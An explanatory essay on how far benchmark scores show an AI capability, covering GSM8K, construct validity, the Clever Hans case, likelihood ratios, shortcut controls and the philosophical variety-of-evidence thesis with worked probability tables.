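# Varied Tests, Single Benchmarks and Shortcut Controls as Evidence of an AI Capability

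## What a test score is evidence of

Much of AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark score is only evidence of an ability, and sometimes weak evidence, because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is named for. But developers publish scores when they release a model, and readers often take them as facts about the model's ability to reason, write software or understand people. Researchers can strengthen the evidence in two main ways. They can give many tests that differ in content and format, on the theory that a model without the ability will fail some of them. Or they can alter a test so that ways of passing it without the ability stop working. Both methods cost money, and neither works in every case.

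### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a well-known benchmark of school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 word problems by human writers, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets (6). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one.

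Each such question, with its accepted answer, is an item. A task is one kind of problem and contains many items; GSM8K has a single task, the school word problem. Its scoring rule is exact match. A model earns the point if and only if its final number is the accepted one, regardless of any working it writes out. Cobbe and colleagues marked solutions in the same way to train a second model to check answers, and found that some solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

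*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The phenomenon in this case is a capability, which is an ability that people cannot observe directly and infer from behaviour across a range of situations. The range matters because saying that a child can do arithmetic means more than that she can do the thousand sums in a certain book.

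In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) distinguishes performance-oriented from capability-oriented evaluation. Performance-oriented evaluation reports how a system did on a particular test, such as the percentage of mazes it solved. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to identify what about the system explains the result, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. Replacing hard mazes with easy ones will raise the percentage, but the maximum size should not change. Capability measures are more useful but harder to get, because an evaluator has to infer them from varied performances, each of which also draws on other abilities.

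The degree to which a score supports claims about the capability a test is meant to measure is its construct validity. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that no instrument reads directly, and psychologists still disagree about what it demands. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

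- Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour, so a valid test should produce scores that correlate with the things theory predicts and not with others.
- Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane looked instead at whether the evidence justifies the inferences that people draw from a score.
- Denny Borsboom set the most demanding standard. On his account the ability must really exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

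Freiesleben prefers the first account for language models, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. The case for varied tests depends little on which account is right, because "having the capability" can mean that a model would succeed across the situations a word like "reasoning" covers, whatever internal mechanism is responsible.

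### Clever Hans

The standard cautionary tale about test scores is that of Hans, a horse who became a sensation in Berlin in 1904. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him with counting balls and a table of letters. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and appeared to add, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made deliberate signalling seem unlikely. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched for tricks and found none.

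Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). When the questioner could see the numeral card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see it, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the same sums were repeated and the questioner knew the answers. When asked to find a written word in a row of placards, he was right 14 out of 14 times if the questioner knew the answer and 0 out of 12 times if not.

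Hans was getting help, and tests with large blinders showed that it was visual. He answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 trials when he could not. After asking a question, people bent their heads forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Once Pfungst had learned the movements, he could get correct answers at will by making them and wrong answers by holding still.

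A shortcut is any way of passing a test that does not use the capability the test is meant to measure. Hans's shortcut worked equally well in arithmetic, reading, the calendar and music, so testing him on varied subjects did not guard against it. Pfungst's blinders and his use of questioners who did not know the answers were shortcut controls, which are changes to a test, or added checks, that show or prevent success by a shortcut. A control may not block a shortcut completely. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and Hans kept trying to peer round them. In the calendar trials, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right even though the questioner did not know them, but the horse's keeper, who did, was standing there. When Pfungst moved on to dates the keeper could not work out, Hans stopped answering correctly.

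Hans took his cue from the person asking rather than the question. A shortcut of this kind, in the scoring or the test environment, is called a loophole. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, also encounter loopholes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without an exposed shortcut in five cases, and the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

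Other shortcuts are in the test items themselves. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes one in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a common-sense test in which a model has to decide what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof by using common sense, or just because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, a model that had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases. It still chose the answer marked correct at least 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

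### What one pass is worth

How strongly a pass counts as evidence of a capability depends on how probable a pass is for a model that has the capability and for a model that lacks it. Suppose the first probability is 0.78 and the second is 0.22. A pass is then about 3.5 times as probable if the model has the capability as if it lacks it. This ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

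To use it, multiply the odds held before the test by the ratio. Someone who thought it equally likely that the model had or lacked the capability started at odds of 1 to 1. After one pass the odds are 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78%. Someone more doubtful, who started at 10%, should now be at about 28%. (Treating the capability as simply present or absent is a simplification. Most abilities come in degrees, and the calculation then needs some agreed level that counts as having it.)

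Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, take the same two quantities from educational testing: the probability s of a "slip", a wrong answer from someone who has the skill, and the probability g of a "guess", a right answer that someone without the skill reaches by chance or by a shortcut. The likelihood ratio for a right answer is then (1 − s)/g. Jo and Wilson argue that a score is always an inference that rests on assumptions of this kind, and that most AI evaluations leave them unstated.

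The two numbers do not have equal influence. The table keeps the first at 0.78, starts from even odds, and varies the second.

| Chance of passing without the capability | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the capability after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 0.22 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 15.6 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 78 | 99% |

Raising the first number to its maximum of 1, so that every capable model passes, increases the 78% in the middle row only to 82%. But the second number can fall towards zero, which increases the ratio without limit. So if capable models usually pass a test, how much evidence a pass provides depends almost entirely on how often models without the capability also pass.

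Hans is the extreme case. Suppose a horse that could read numerals would get 98% right under any conditions. Hans, who could not read them, also got 98% right in the ordinary procedure. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer was therefore 1, and no number of correct answers was evidence about whether he could read. When Pfungst used a questioner who did not know the answer, Hans got only 8% right. The questions were no harder, but a horse that could not read was now much less likely to answer correctly, so the ratio rose to about 12.

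A long test makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for a high score. On 100 questions with four options each, the chance of getting at least half right by blind guessing is below one in a million. But a long test doesn't rule out a shortcut, which is a way to get answers right without the capability being tested, because a shortcut that works on the first question probably works on the rest. Adding more questions of the same sort makes the score more precise without showing whether it reflects the capability or a shortcut.

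The second number also depends on who is taking the test. Freiesleben points out that a test suited to people may not suit language models, whose training data can include the items. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A child who gets 95% on unseen word problems has almost certainly worked them out, but a model with the same score may have seen some of them in training, so its score is weaker evidence of ability. Bean and colleagues judge that contamination has probably happened with GSM8K, because models scored markedly lower on a fresh set of similar problems written by other researchers.

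Evaluators can't work out the second number from a published score. They have to estimate it separately, either by giving the test to systems known to lack the capability or by removing a suspected shortcut and measuring how much the score drops.

### Many tests of one capability, or of many

People give models many tests for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is to become more certain about a single capability. A battery is a set of tests that differ in content, format or scoring but are meant to provide evidence about the same capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for using one. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular benchmark, because they want it to file taxes or price insurance. If there were only one mathematics benchmark and it was flawed, they would have no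 other measurement to rely on. But there are many, and Kearns expects the separate measurements to improve the estimate by the law of large numbers. They will do so only to the extent that the tests do not all go wrong in the same way.

The other reason to use varied tests is coverage. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to world history. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes GSM8K as one of many scenarios, and also measures fairness and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates several capabilities of a system at once, with a range of uncertainty for each, so the final profile shows that a capability with little evidence behind it is still uncertain.

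Both exercises produce a long table of scores, which is probably why people confuse them. But when forty tests cover forty capabilities, the evidence for each capability comes from a single test. If the law questions contain a shortcut, a good anatomy score won't reveal it. Broad suites carry a further risk, raised by Deborah Raji and colleagues in 2021, that a benchmark presented as a measure of general ability misrepresents what it can measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) treats their work as a central reference in the literature. The choice between adding varied tests and tightening existing ones arises mainly with the first aim, where all the tests are supposed to provide evidence about one claim.

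### A review of 445 benchmarks

The largest survey of how well benchmark designers support the step from score to capability is by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what the task was, how scoring worked and what its designers claimed. Second reviewers repeated this for 46 articles. Agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the survey's percentages are better read as rough proportions than as exact counts.

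In 78.2% of the articles, researchers defined what they meant to measure. Bean and colleagues class 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (The raw counts in their appendix, 225 contested against 203 widely agreed, suggest a slightly larger share.) If researchers cannot agree on what counts as "harmlessness", they cannot agree on which models lack it, so the rate at which such models pass has no fixed value, and neither does the likelihood ratio.

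Designers also tend to use items that are readily available, which statisticians call convenience sampling. They relied on it entirely in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score is little evidence of how well a model will handle awkward ones.

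Nearly three in five benchmarks used a single response format: 18.5% had only multiple choice, 17.8% only free response, 13.2% only short answers and 8.6% only some other structured format. Scores on any one of these benchmarks can't separate skill at the subject from skill at the format. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence of validity was offered for 53.4%, counting even designers' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, the check most similar to using a battery of tests.

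*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity or evidence for it. The review's figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because when nobody has shown that a test is valid, the value of a pass is unknown but not necessarily zero. The reviewers judged that the articles' claims fit the scope of the articles' own definitions in 435 cases and exceeded or missed it in 18. Bean and colleagues also call GSM8K a generally valid benchmark of school mathematics, and think the trouble starts when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". Their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024, before many of the current tests of AI agents existed.

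One of the review's eight closing recommendations is to identify the sub-components of a phenomenon and measure them separately, since 61.2% of the benchmarks dealt with something composite. Most designers who face the problem seem to do this already. In the raw counts, 261 benchmarks measured the parts separately and 46 did not. The recommendation still applies to GSM8K. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of the problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest rating each problem for how much of each it requires.

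Another recommendation concerns confounding subtasks, which are things a model must do to earn the point besides the skill being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a data notation that some models handle badly, and others have complicated instructions or assume background knowledge. A model that reasons well but gets the format wrong will fail. The proposed remedies are to test the subtask alone and adjust the score, or to allow retries so that formatting errors do not count as reasoning failures. For GSM8K, where arithmetic mistakes can hide sound reasoning, a model could submit its answer as an expression and let the scoring program calculate the result.

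These remedies raise the chance that a capable model passes. That matters a good deal if the format makes most capable models fail, but much less if they already pass four times in five. The advice on contamination addresses the second probability, the chance that a model without the capability passes. It recommends checking for contamination when the benchmark is new and keeping some items unpublished so that later models cannot have trained on them.

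## Why passing varied tests counts for more

Keeping test items secret makes it harder to pass one test without the capability. Giving a battery of different tests can make it harder still, because a model without the capability has to get through all of them. The argument that passing a varied battery is stronger evidence than passing one test goes as follows:

1. A model that passes a test did so either by using the capability or by a shortcut.
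2. A shortcut that works on one test seldom works on another with different content and a different format.
3. So a model without the capability can pass all the tests only if it happens to have a working shortcut for each, which would take several coincidences.
4. A model with the capability would be likely to pass all of them, and for the same reason each time.
5. Passing them all is therefore much more probable if the model has the capability than if it lacks it, and the difference is greater than for any single test.

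Suppose a capable model passes each test with probability 0.78, a model without the capability passes with probability 0.22, and the results are independent. The capable model then has a 29% chance of passing all five of five tests, and the other model has about a 0.05% chance. Passing all five is therefore about 560 times as likely with the capability as without it, while passing a single test is about 3.5 times as likely. Five passes are strong evidence because a model without the capability almost never achieves them, even though a capable model will also usually fail at least one test.

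Step 1 is true by definition if lucky guesses count as shortcuts, but it simplifies, because a model may reason through the easy items and use a shortcut on the rest. Most of the argument depends on step 2, which is a factual claim and can be false. It was false for Clever Hans, whose success in four subjects required only one coincidence.

Step 4 includes the word "likely" because a capable model can still fail a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows up on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording confuses her. A language model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on its output, even while assigning higher probability to the right answer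 than to the wrong one.

A sceptic can always imagine a model that has a separate trick for every test. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses a similar objection, about whether models that have useful representations must also have a general capacity to acquire them. It answers that scientists can accept an explanation of a broad range of successes without ruling out every imaginable alternative. But if two explanations predict exactly the same successes of one type, more successes of that type cannot decide between them.

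*From Probability to Consilience* (2020), a paper on how people judge explanations, adds that an explanation gets credit for connecting results only if those results could have varied separately. If the first result already determines the second, the second adds nothing to explain. An evaluator therefore has no more to explain when a model passes the same test twice than when it passes once.

People also use the argument in reverse, to cast doubt on a capability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the Robustness Strategy and illustrates it with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors, and so may be cheating. A model with a capability should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough, so failure on some of them is a reason to doubt that it has the capability.

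### The argument applied to language models

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) spells out reasoning that language researchers usually leave implicit: doing a task well requires certain capabilities that competent speakers have, so a system that does the task well has made progress towards competent language use. But perhaps only people need those capabilities to do the task, because they would never pick up the statistical patterns that a program can exploit.

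Schlangen gives the example of a data set of questions about images in which statements are true if and only if they mention giraffes. A model could do well on it without looking at the images. Similarly, models with no access to the images got competitive scores on the first large data set for the task, and other researchers then built a less biased version.

Schlangen describes two ways to get further support. One is to collect a second data set for the same task in a different way and check that a model trained on the first also does well on the second. The other is to find a different task that seems to need similar capabilities. This tests a weaker prediction, that a similar type of learning algorithm should be able to learn the new task too. In 2020 researchers commonly trained a model on each benchmark's own examples, so a good score partly reflected what an algorithm could learn from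 those examples. Evaluators can now give one general-purpose model both tests without training it for either, which makes the comparison more direct.

Schlangen also found that researchers had done little to work out what success at one task implies for others, and had no theory of how language competence divides into separate capabilities. This is a problem for step 4 because, without such a theory, an evaluator who says that two tests draw on the same capability is partly guessing.

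Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, recommend testing an ability across a variety of tasks, prompts and scenarios. In one of their examples, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It can do well by answering yes whenever the two sentences share many words, and its score may fall to chance when researchers remove that pattern. They do not think variety alone solves this problem, and they expect it to be worse in large, mixed collections such as BIG-bench, presumably because it is hard to check so many tasks for shortcuts.

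A recent study combines varied tasks with a control in each. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the view that language models only reproduce surface patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages in ordinary prose, gave no examples, and asked models to follow the rules. There were three families of task:

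- One compared the effect of mentioning a rule in the prompt with the effect of telling the model to use it.
- Another gave instructions that made familiar similarities of meaning irrelevant.
- The last asked for translations that kept the relations between words but looked very different on the surface.

In each family, familiar word patterns often favoured a wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues ran each rule 50 times on each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one set-up, and most rules were clearly followed by most set-ups. A trick based on surface patterns would have to work in three different ways, and each time give the right answer even though those patterns often favour a wrong one.

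That is good evidence for Zimmerman and colleagues' modest conclusion that some language models form some abstractions based on meaning. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because Step 3 concerns one model that passes every test. If different models pass different tests, explaining each model's results takes fewer coincidences.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have debated the same argument as it applies to experiments. The variety-of-evidence thesis is that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found exceptions to this thesis, which some philosophers had believed they had proved. When instruments are not fully reliable, several positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than the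 same number from independent instruments.

The exceptions depended partly on the assumed behavior of an unreliable instrument. Bovens and Hartmann assumed that it gives random answers, so repeated positive results from one instrument were evidence that it was working properly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumed that it is systematically biased in one direction. Such bias seems closer to how shortcuts work, because a model that has found one can usually reuse it.

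Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extended this approach to hypotheses that people test through their consequences. In testing terms, the hypothesis is that a model has a capability. An aspect is a particular consequence of having the capability that a test checks for. If the capability is mathematical reasoning, one aspect might be solving unfamiliar word problems and another might be finding the mistake in a worked solution. The calculation needs four numbers:

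- *p* is the probability that the aspect holds if the model has the capability. In the example below it is 0.9.
- *q* is the probability that the aspect holds if the model lacks the capability. It must be lower than *p*, and here it is 0.1.
- *r* is the probability that the test is sound, meaning that the model passes if and only if the aspect holds. Here it is 0.7.
- *α* (alpha) is the probability that an unsound test errs towards a pass. The model then passes whether or not the aspect holds. Other unsound tests produce a fail regardless, perhaps because they demand a format that the model cannot produce. Here *α* is 0.5.

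A model without the capability can therefore pass in two ways. The test may be unsound, or the test may be sound and the aspect may hold for some other reason, such as a narrow skill at word problems. Both are shortcuts in the broad sense, but in this calculation "shortcut" means only a fault in the test, and *q* covers narrow skills.

The probability that a test has a shortcut is *α*(1 − *r*), or 0.15, denoted *b* in the formulas below. A capable model passes a single test with probability *pr* + *b*, which is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. A model without the capability passes with probability *qr* + *b*, which is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. One pass therefore raises the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to 78%.

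### Two ways for tests to differ

Claveau and Grenier distinguish two kinds of variety. Tests may have separate shortcuts, which means that the reasons one might be unsound mostly do not apply to the other. Or they may check different aspects of the capability. Imagine a multiple-choice test of word problems in which the right option might always be the longest. An evaluator could add any of four tests:

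- another multiple-choice set of word problems by the same writers (A)
- a set of word problems with typed answers, where the length of the options cannot help (B)
- a multiple-choice test of finding mistakes by the same writers (C)
- a test of finding mistakes with typed answers (D)

The table gives the results for each choice, starting from even odds. The ratios show how much more probable two passes are with the capability than without it. Claveau and Grenier use the inverse ratios. The last column extends their two-test calculation to five tests of the same kind.

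| Structure | Likelihood ratio for two passes | Value | Probability after two passes | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same aspect, shared shortcut | (*pr* + *b*) / (*qr* + *b*) | 3.5 | 78% | 78% |
| B: same aspect, separate shortcuts | (*pr*² + 2*prb* + *b*²) / (*qr*² + 2*qrb* + *b*²) | 7.1 | 88% | 90% |
| C: different aspects, shared shortcut | (*p*²*r* + *b*) / (*q*²*r* + *b*) | 4.6 | 82% | 79% |
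| D: different aspects, separate shortcuts | ((*pr* + *b*) / (*qr* + *b*))² | 12.6 | 93% | 99.8% |

With the same aspect and a shared shortcut, the second result must match the first, so it adds nothing. With the same aspect but separate shortcuts, a model can pass both tests in three ways, which correspond to the three terms in the formula. Both tests may be sound and the aspect hold, one may be sound while the other has a shortcut, or both may have shortcuts. With different aspects and a shared shortcut, either both aspects hold and the tests are sound, or the shortcut lets the model pass both. With different aspects and separate shortcuts, the results are independent both for a model with the capability and for a model without it, so the ratio for one test is squared.

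Claveau and Grenier prove two general results about these structures. They assume that each test is equally good alone, so only the combination differs. Proposition 1 is that two passes are always stronger evidence when the tests have different aspects and separate shortcuts than when they share both. This is because the ratio for one pass is above 1 whenever *p* is greater than *q*, and squaring a number above 1 makes it larger.

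Proposition 2 is that passing tests with separate shortcuts is always stronger evidence than passing tests with a shared one, whether the tests check the same aspect or different aspects. For tests of the same aspect, this reduces to the condition that *r* + *b* is greater than zero, which is always true. Testing a second aspect, however, does not always give stronger evidence than testing the first one again, and in some conditions it gives weaker evidence.

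At the example values, separate shortcuts also help more than different aspects, raising the probability that the model has the capability from 78% to 88% rather than to 82%. A model without the capability has a 22% chance of passing, with 15 points from the shortcut and 7 from the tested aspect holding anyway. Giving the tests separate shortcuts cuts the 15 points to about 2, because both tests must then be faulty for the model to pass this way. Testing different aspects cuts the 7 points to less than 1 but leaves the 15 unchanged.

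The order reverses if the tests are sound often enough. If *r* is 0.95 and the other values stay the same, two passes give 90% with separate shortcuts alone and 96% with different aspects alone. The two are about equal when *r* is 0.84. Evaluators seldom know *r*, and Bean and colleagues found no evidence of validity for nearly half of the benchmarks they reviewed. Where nobody has looked for shortcuts, it seems safer to assume that *r* is fairly low and to check first that the tests do not share a shortcut.

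Either kind of variety alone provides limited evidence. If all the tests check one aspect, the ratio can't exceed *p*/*q*, which is 9 here, so the probability levels off at 90%. Even if we knew for certain that the model could solve new word problems, it might have only a narrow skill at them. If all the tests share a shortcut, five passes on five aspects leave the probability at 79%, slightly lower than after two passes. A capable model has about a 44% chance of failing at least one of the five tests, whereas a model using a shortcut that always works would pass them all.

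Most real tests are only partly independent of each other. Claveau and Grenier point out that two experiments run by one team with different apparatus are less independent than two run by different teams, and that even different teams may rely on the same mistaken assumption. The same problem arises when two benchmarks have different authors but take their questions from the same websites.

The definition of variety is also disputed. Some accounts define it through the probabilities of the statements that make up the evidence. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) argues that two such accounts measure how the evidence is described rather than a real property of it. Claveau and Grenier's definitions seem less open to this objection, because whether two tests share a fault does not depend on how an evaluator words the results.

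### Eliminating rival explanations

The philosopher Paul Horwich offered a different explanation in 1982, arguing that varied evidence is stronger because it rules out more competing hypotheses. His standard example is fitting a curve to data. If a few points on a straight line are bunched together, many other lines and curves also pass close to them, but far fewer simple alternatives fit when the points are spread out along the line.

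Grammar tests of language models illustrate this. A model that gives a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table" may have learned that a verb agrees with its subject, or may just have seen "keys are" more often than "keys is". The sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" separates the two explanations, because six words stand between the noun and the verb. A model might still rely on which nouns and verbs tend to appear in the same sentence. Researchers have therefore used grammatical nonsense, such as sentences about green ideas that sleep. Mahowald and colleagues report that models handle agreement well even there, in several languages.

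Invented words are a harder test of whether a model has abstract grammatical categories. BERT, an early language model, could partly work out from phrases like "the blick" that "blick" was a noun, but only after repeated examples. In each case the researchers chose sentences on which a particular rival explanation would fail.

Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, examines the philosopher Andrew Wayne's formal version of Horwich's idea. On this version, one body of evidence is more varied than another if it is less probable under every rival hypothesis. Wayne gave an example in which the more varied evidence supports the tested hypothesis less. The hypothesis starts at 20% and has two rivals. Under the tested hypothesis, the varied evidence has a probability of 0.2 and the similar evidence 0.6. The varied evidence has a probability of 0.4 under both rivals, while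 the similar evidence has a probability of 0.5 under one and 0.6 under the other. The varied evidence lowers the hypothesis from 20% to 11%, and the similar evidence raises it to 21%.

Fitelson thinks this example is unfair to Horwich because its varied evidence counts against the hypothesis. In the same way, passing a battery of tests would count against a capability if the tests were so awkward that capable models passed them less often than other models. Fitelson adds the conditions that the hypothesis being tested must make both bodies of evidence equally probable and that both must support it. Under these conditions, Horwich's claim is a theorem.

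If capable models are equally likely to pass two batteries, and every rival explanation makes passing the first less probable, then passing the first has the higher likelihood ratio. An evaluator still needs to know whether the rival explanations make passing less probable on tests that look varied. Fitelson shows that they may not. Suppose the true curve is complicated and its only rival is a straight line. Points on the curve that are spread out may happen to fall exactly on the line, while points that are close together miss it. The data that look more varied would then be worse at ruling out the line.

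Landes (2020), in *Variety of Evidence and the Elimination of Hypotheses*, shows how to construct such cases for a large class of definitions of variety. One case has four hypotheses about a quantity between 0 and 3. The simplest hypothesis makes low values the most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 3. The other three are curves that make values near 0 very unlikely. The less varied evidence puts the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and the more varied evidence puts it in a wider range, from about 0.86 to 1.

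Both bodies of evidence have the same probability under the simple hypothesis, about 6.6%, so the comparison meets Fitelson's condition. Under the rivals, the narrow evidence has a probability of about 1% or less, but the more varied evidence has a probability of about 6%. If all four hypotheses start at 25%, the narrow evidence raises the simple one to 76%, while the more varied evidence raises it only to 27%.

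Landes concludes that the eliminative account supports the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a narrow domain. His example shows that spreading tests more widely does not always rule out more explanations. He chose the rival curves to make the example work, so it does not show how often real evidence behaves this way.

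## When more variety adds little or misleads

Tests can cover many aspects of a capability and still all have the same fault. Suppose one team writes ten multiple-choice tests of mathematical reasoning, and the right option is always the longest. A model that picks the longest option would pass all ten, as well as an eleventh test with the same fault.

### A shortcut that works on every test

The values *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 are the same as before, but the tests now share their faults. There is a 70% chance (*r*) that they are all sound, and a 15% chance (*b*) that they all contain a shortcut that always works. In the remaining 15% of cases, a shared fault makes every model fail.

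A model can then pass all *n* tests either because the tests are sound and all *n* aspects hold, or because the shortcut is present. The probability of passing all of them is *rp*ⁿ + *b* for a capable model and *rq*ⁿ + *b* for a model without the capability. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The table starts from even odds.

| Tests passed, out of the same number | Chance if capable | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the capability | Probability of the shortcut |
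|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.220 | 3.5 | 78% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.157 | 4.6 | 82% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.151 | 4.4 | 81% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.150 | 3.8 | 79% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.394 | 0.150 | 2.6 | 72% | 55% |

The second test helps because most models that passed the first through a narrow skill fail it. After that, models without the capability pass almost entirely by the shortcut, so further tests exclude few of them while still excluding some capable models. If a capable model has a 90% chance of having each aspect, it has only a 35% chance of having all ten. As tests are added, a perfect record becomes rarer among capable models but stays about as common among the others. Passing tests of six different aspects is already slightly weaker evidence of the capability than passing one test, and with enough tests a perfect record becomes evidence of the shortcut instead.

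The last column gives another way to get the same result. After ten passes, the shortcut is 55% likely. If it exists, the passes are not evidence of the capability, whose probability is still 50%. If it does not exist, the model is almost certainly capable. Weighting the two cases gives a 72% probability of the capability. With more and more passes, the shortcut becomes nearly certain and the probability of the capability falls back towards 50%.

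Oddly, under these assumptions, a model that failed one of the ten tests would be more likely to have the capability than one that passed them all. Nine passes would be almost conclusive, because a model using a shortcut that always works would have passed all ten tests. Real shortcuts are less dependable, but a perfect record would still be weaker evidence if this one worked on each test with probability 0.95. The probability that the model has the capability would then be 87% after nine passes out of ten and 79% after ten.

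The probability falls only if capable models sometimes fail. If *p* were 0.99, ten passes would give 84%, and if *p* were 1 the probability would never fall. Even then, it would never rise above 85%, however many tests the model passed, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed (*r* + *b*)/*b*, or 5.7. This ceiling is more robust than the fall, which also assumes that a capable model's failures on different aspects are independent. If some capable models are strong at everything, perfect records will be more common among capable models, and less suspicious.

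An evaluator seldom knows that the tests share a shortcut, but even a modest suspicion weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tests have entirely separate faults and a 10% chance that they share them all. Five passes then give a 95% probability that the system has the capability, compared with 99.8% if the faults were certainly separate. With the same 10% chance of shared faults, ten passes give only 88%.

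### Evidence that is too good to be true

The same effect appears wherever one fault can affect every result of a procedure. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse it with an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain. The pot is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy, and a laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results out of five make a British origin about 95% likely. Further positives lower that probability, because an unbroken run suggests that the pot came from one of these makers. After twenty positives out of twenty, it is about 62%.

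Their second case is a police line-up. They draw on an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, witnesses still chose someone 80% of the time, or about 13% for each of six people. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

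*Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a reply on a statistics blog, calls the mathematics interesting but objects that the paper has no data on real line-ups and probably depends heavily on an assumption of independence. Readers added that one striking feature, such as hair colour, may mislead all the witnesses without any misconduct by the police. The objection seems fair about the exact percentages. Gunn and colleagues say that real bias comes in many degrees, and that they used only two levels because they lacked data for more. The percentages for AI tests above are no better supported, since nobody has measured *r* or *b* for a typical battery.

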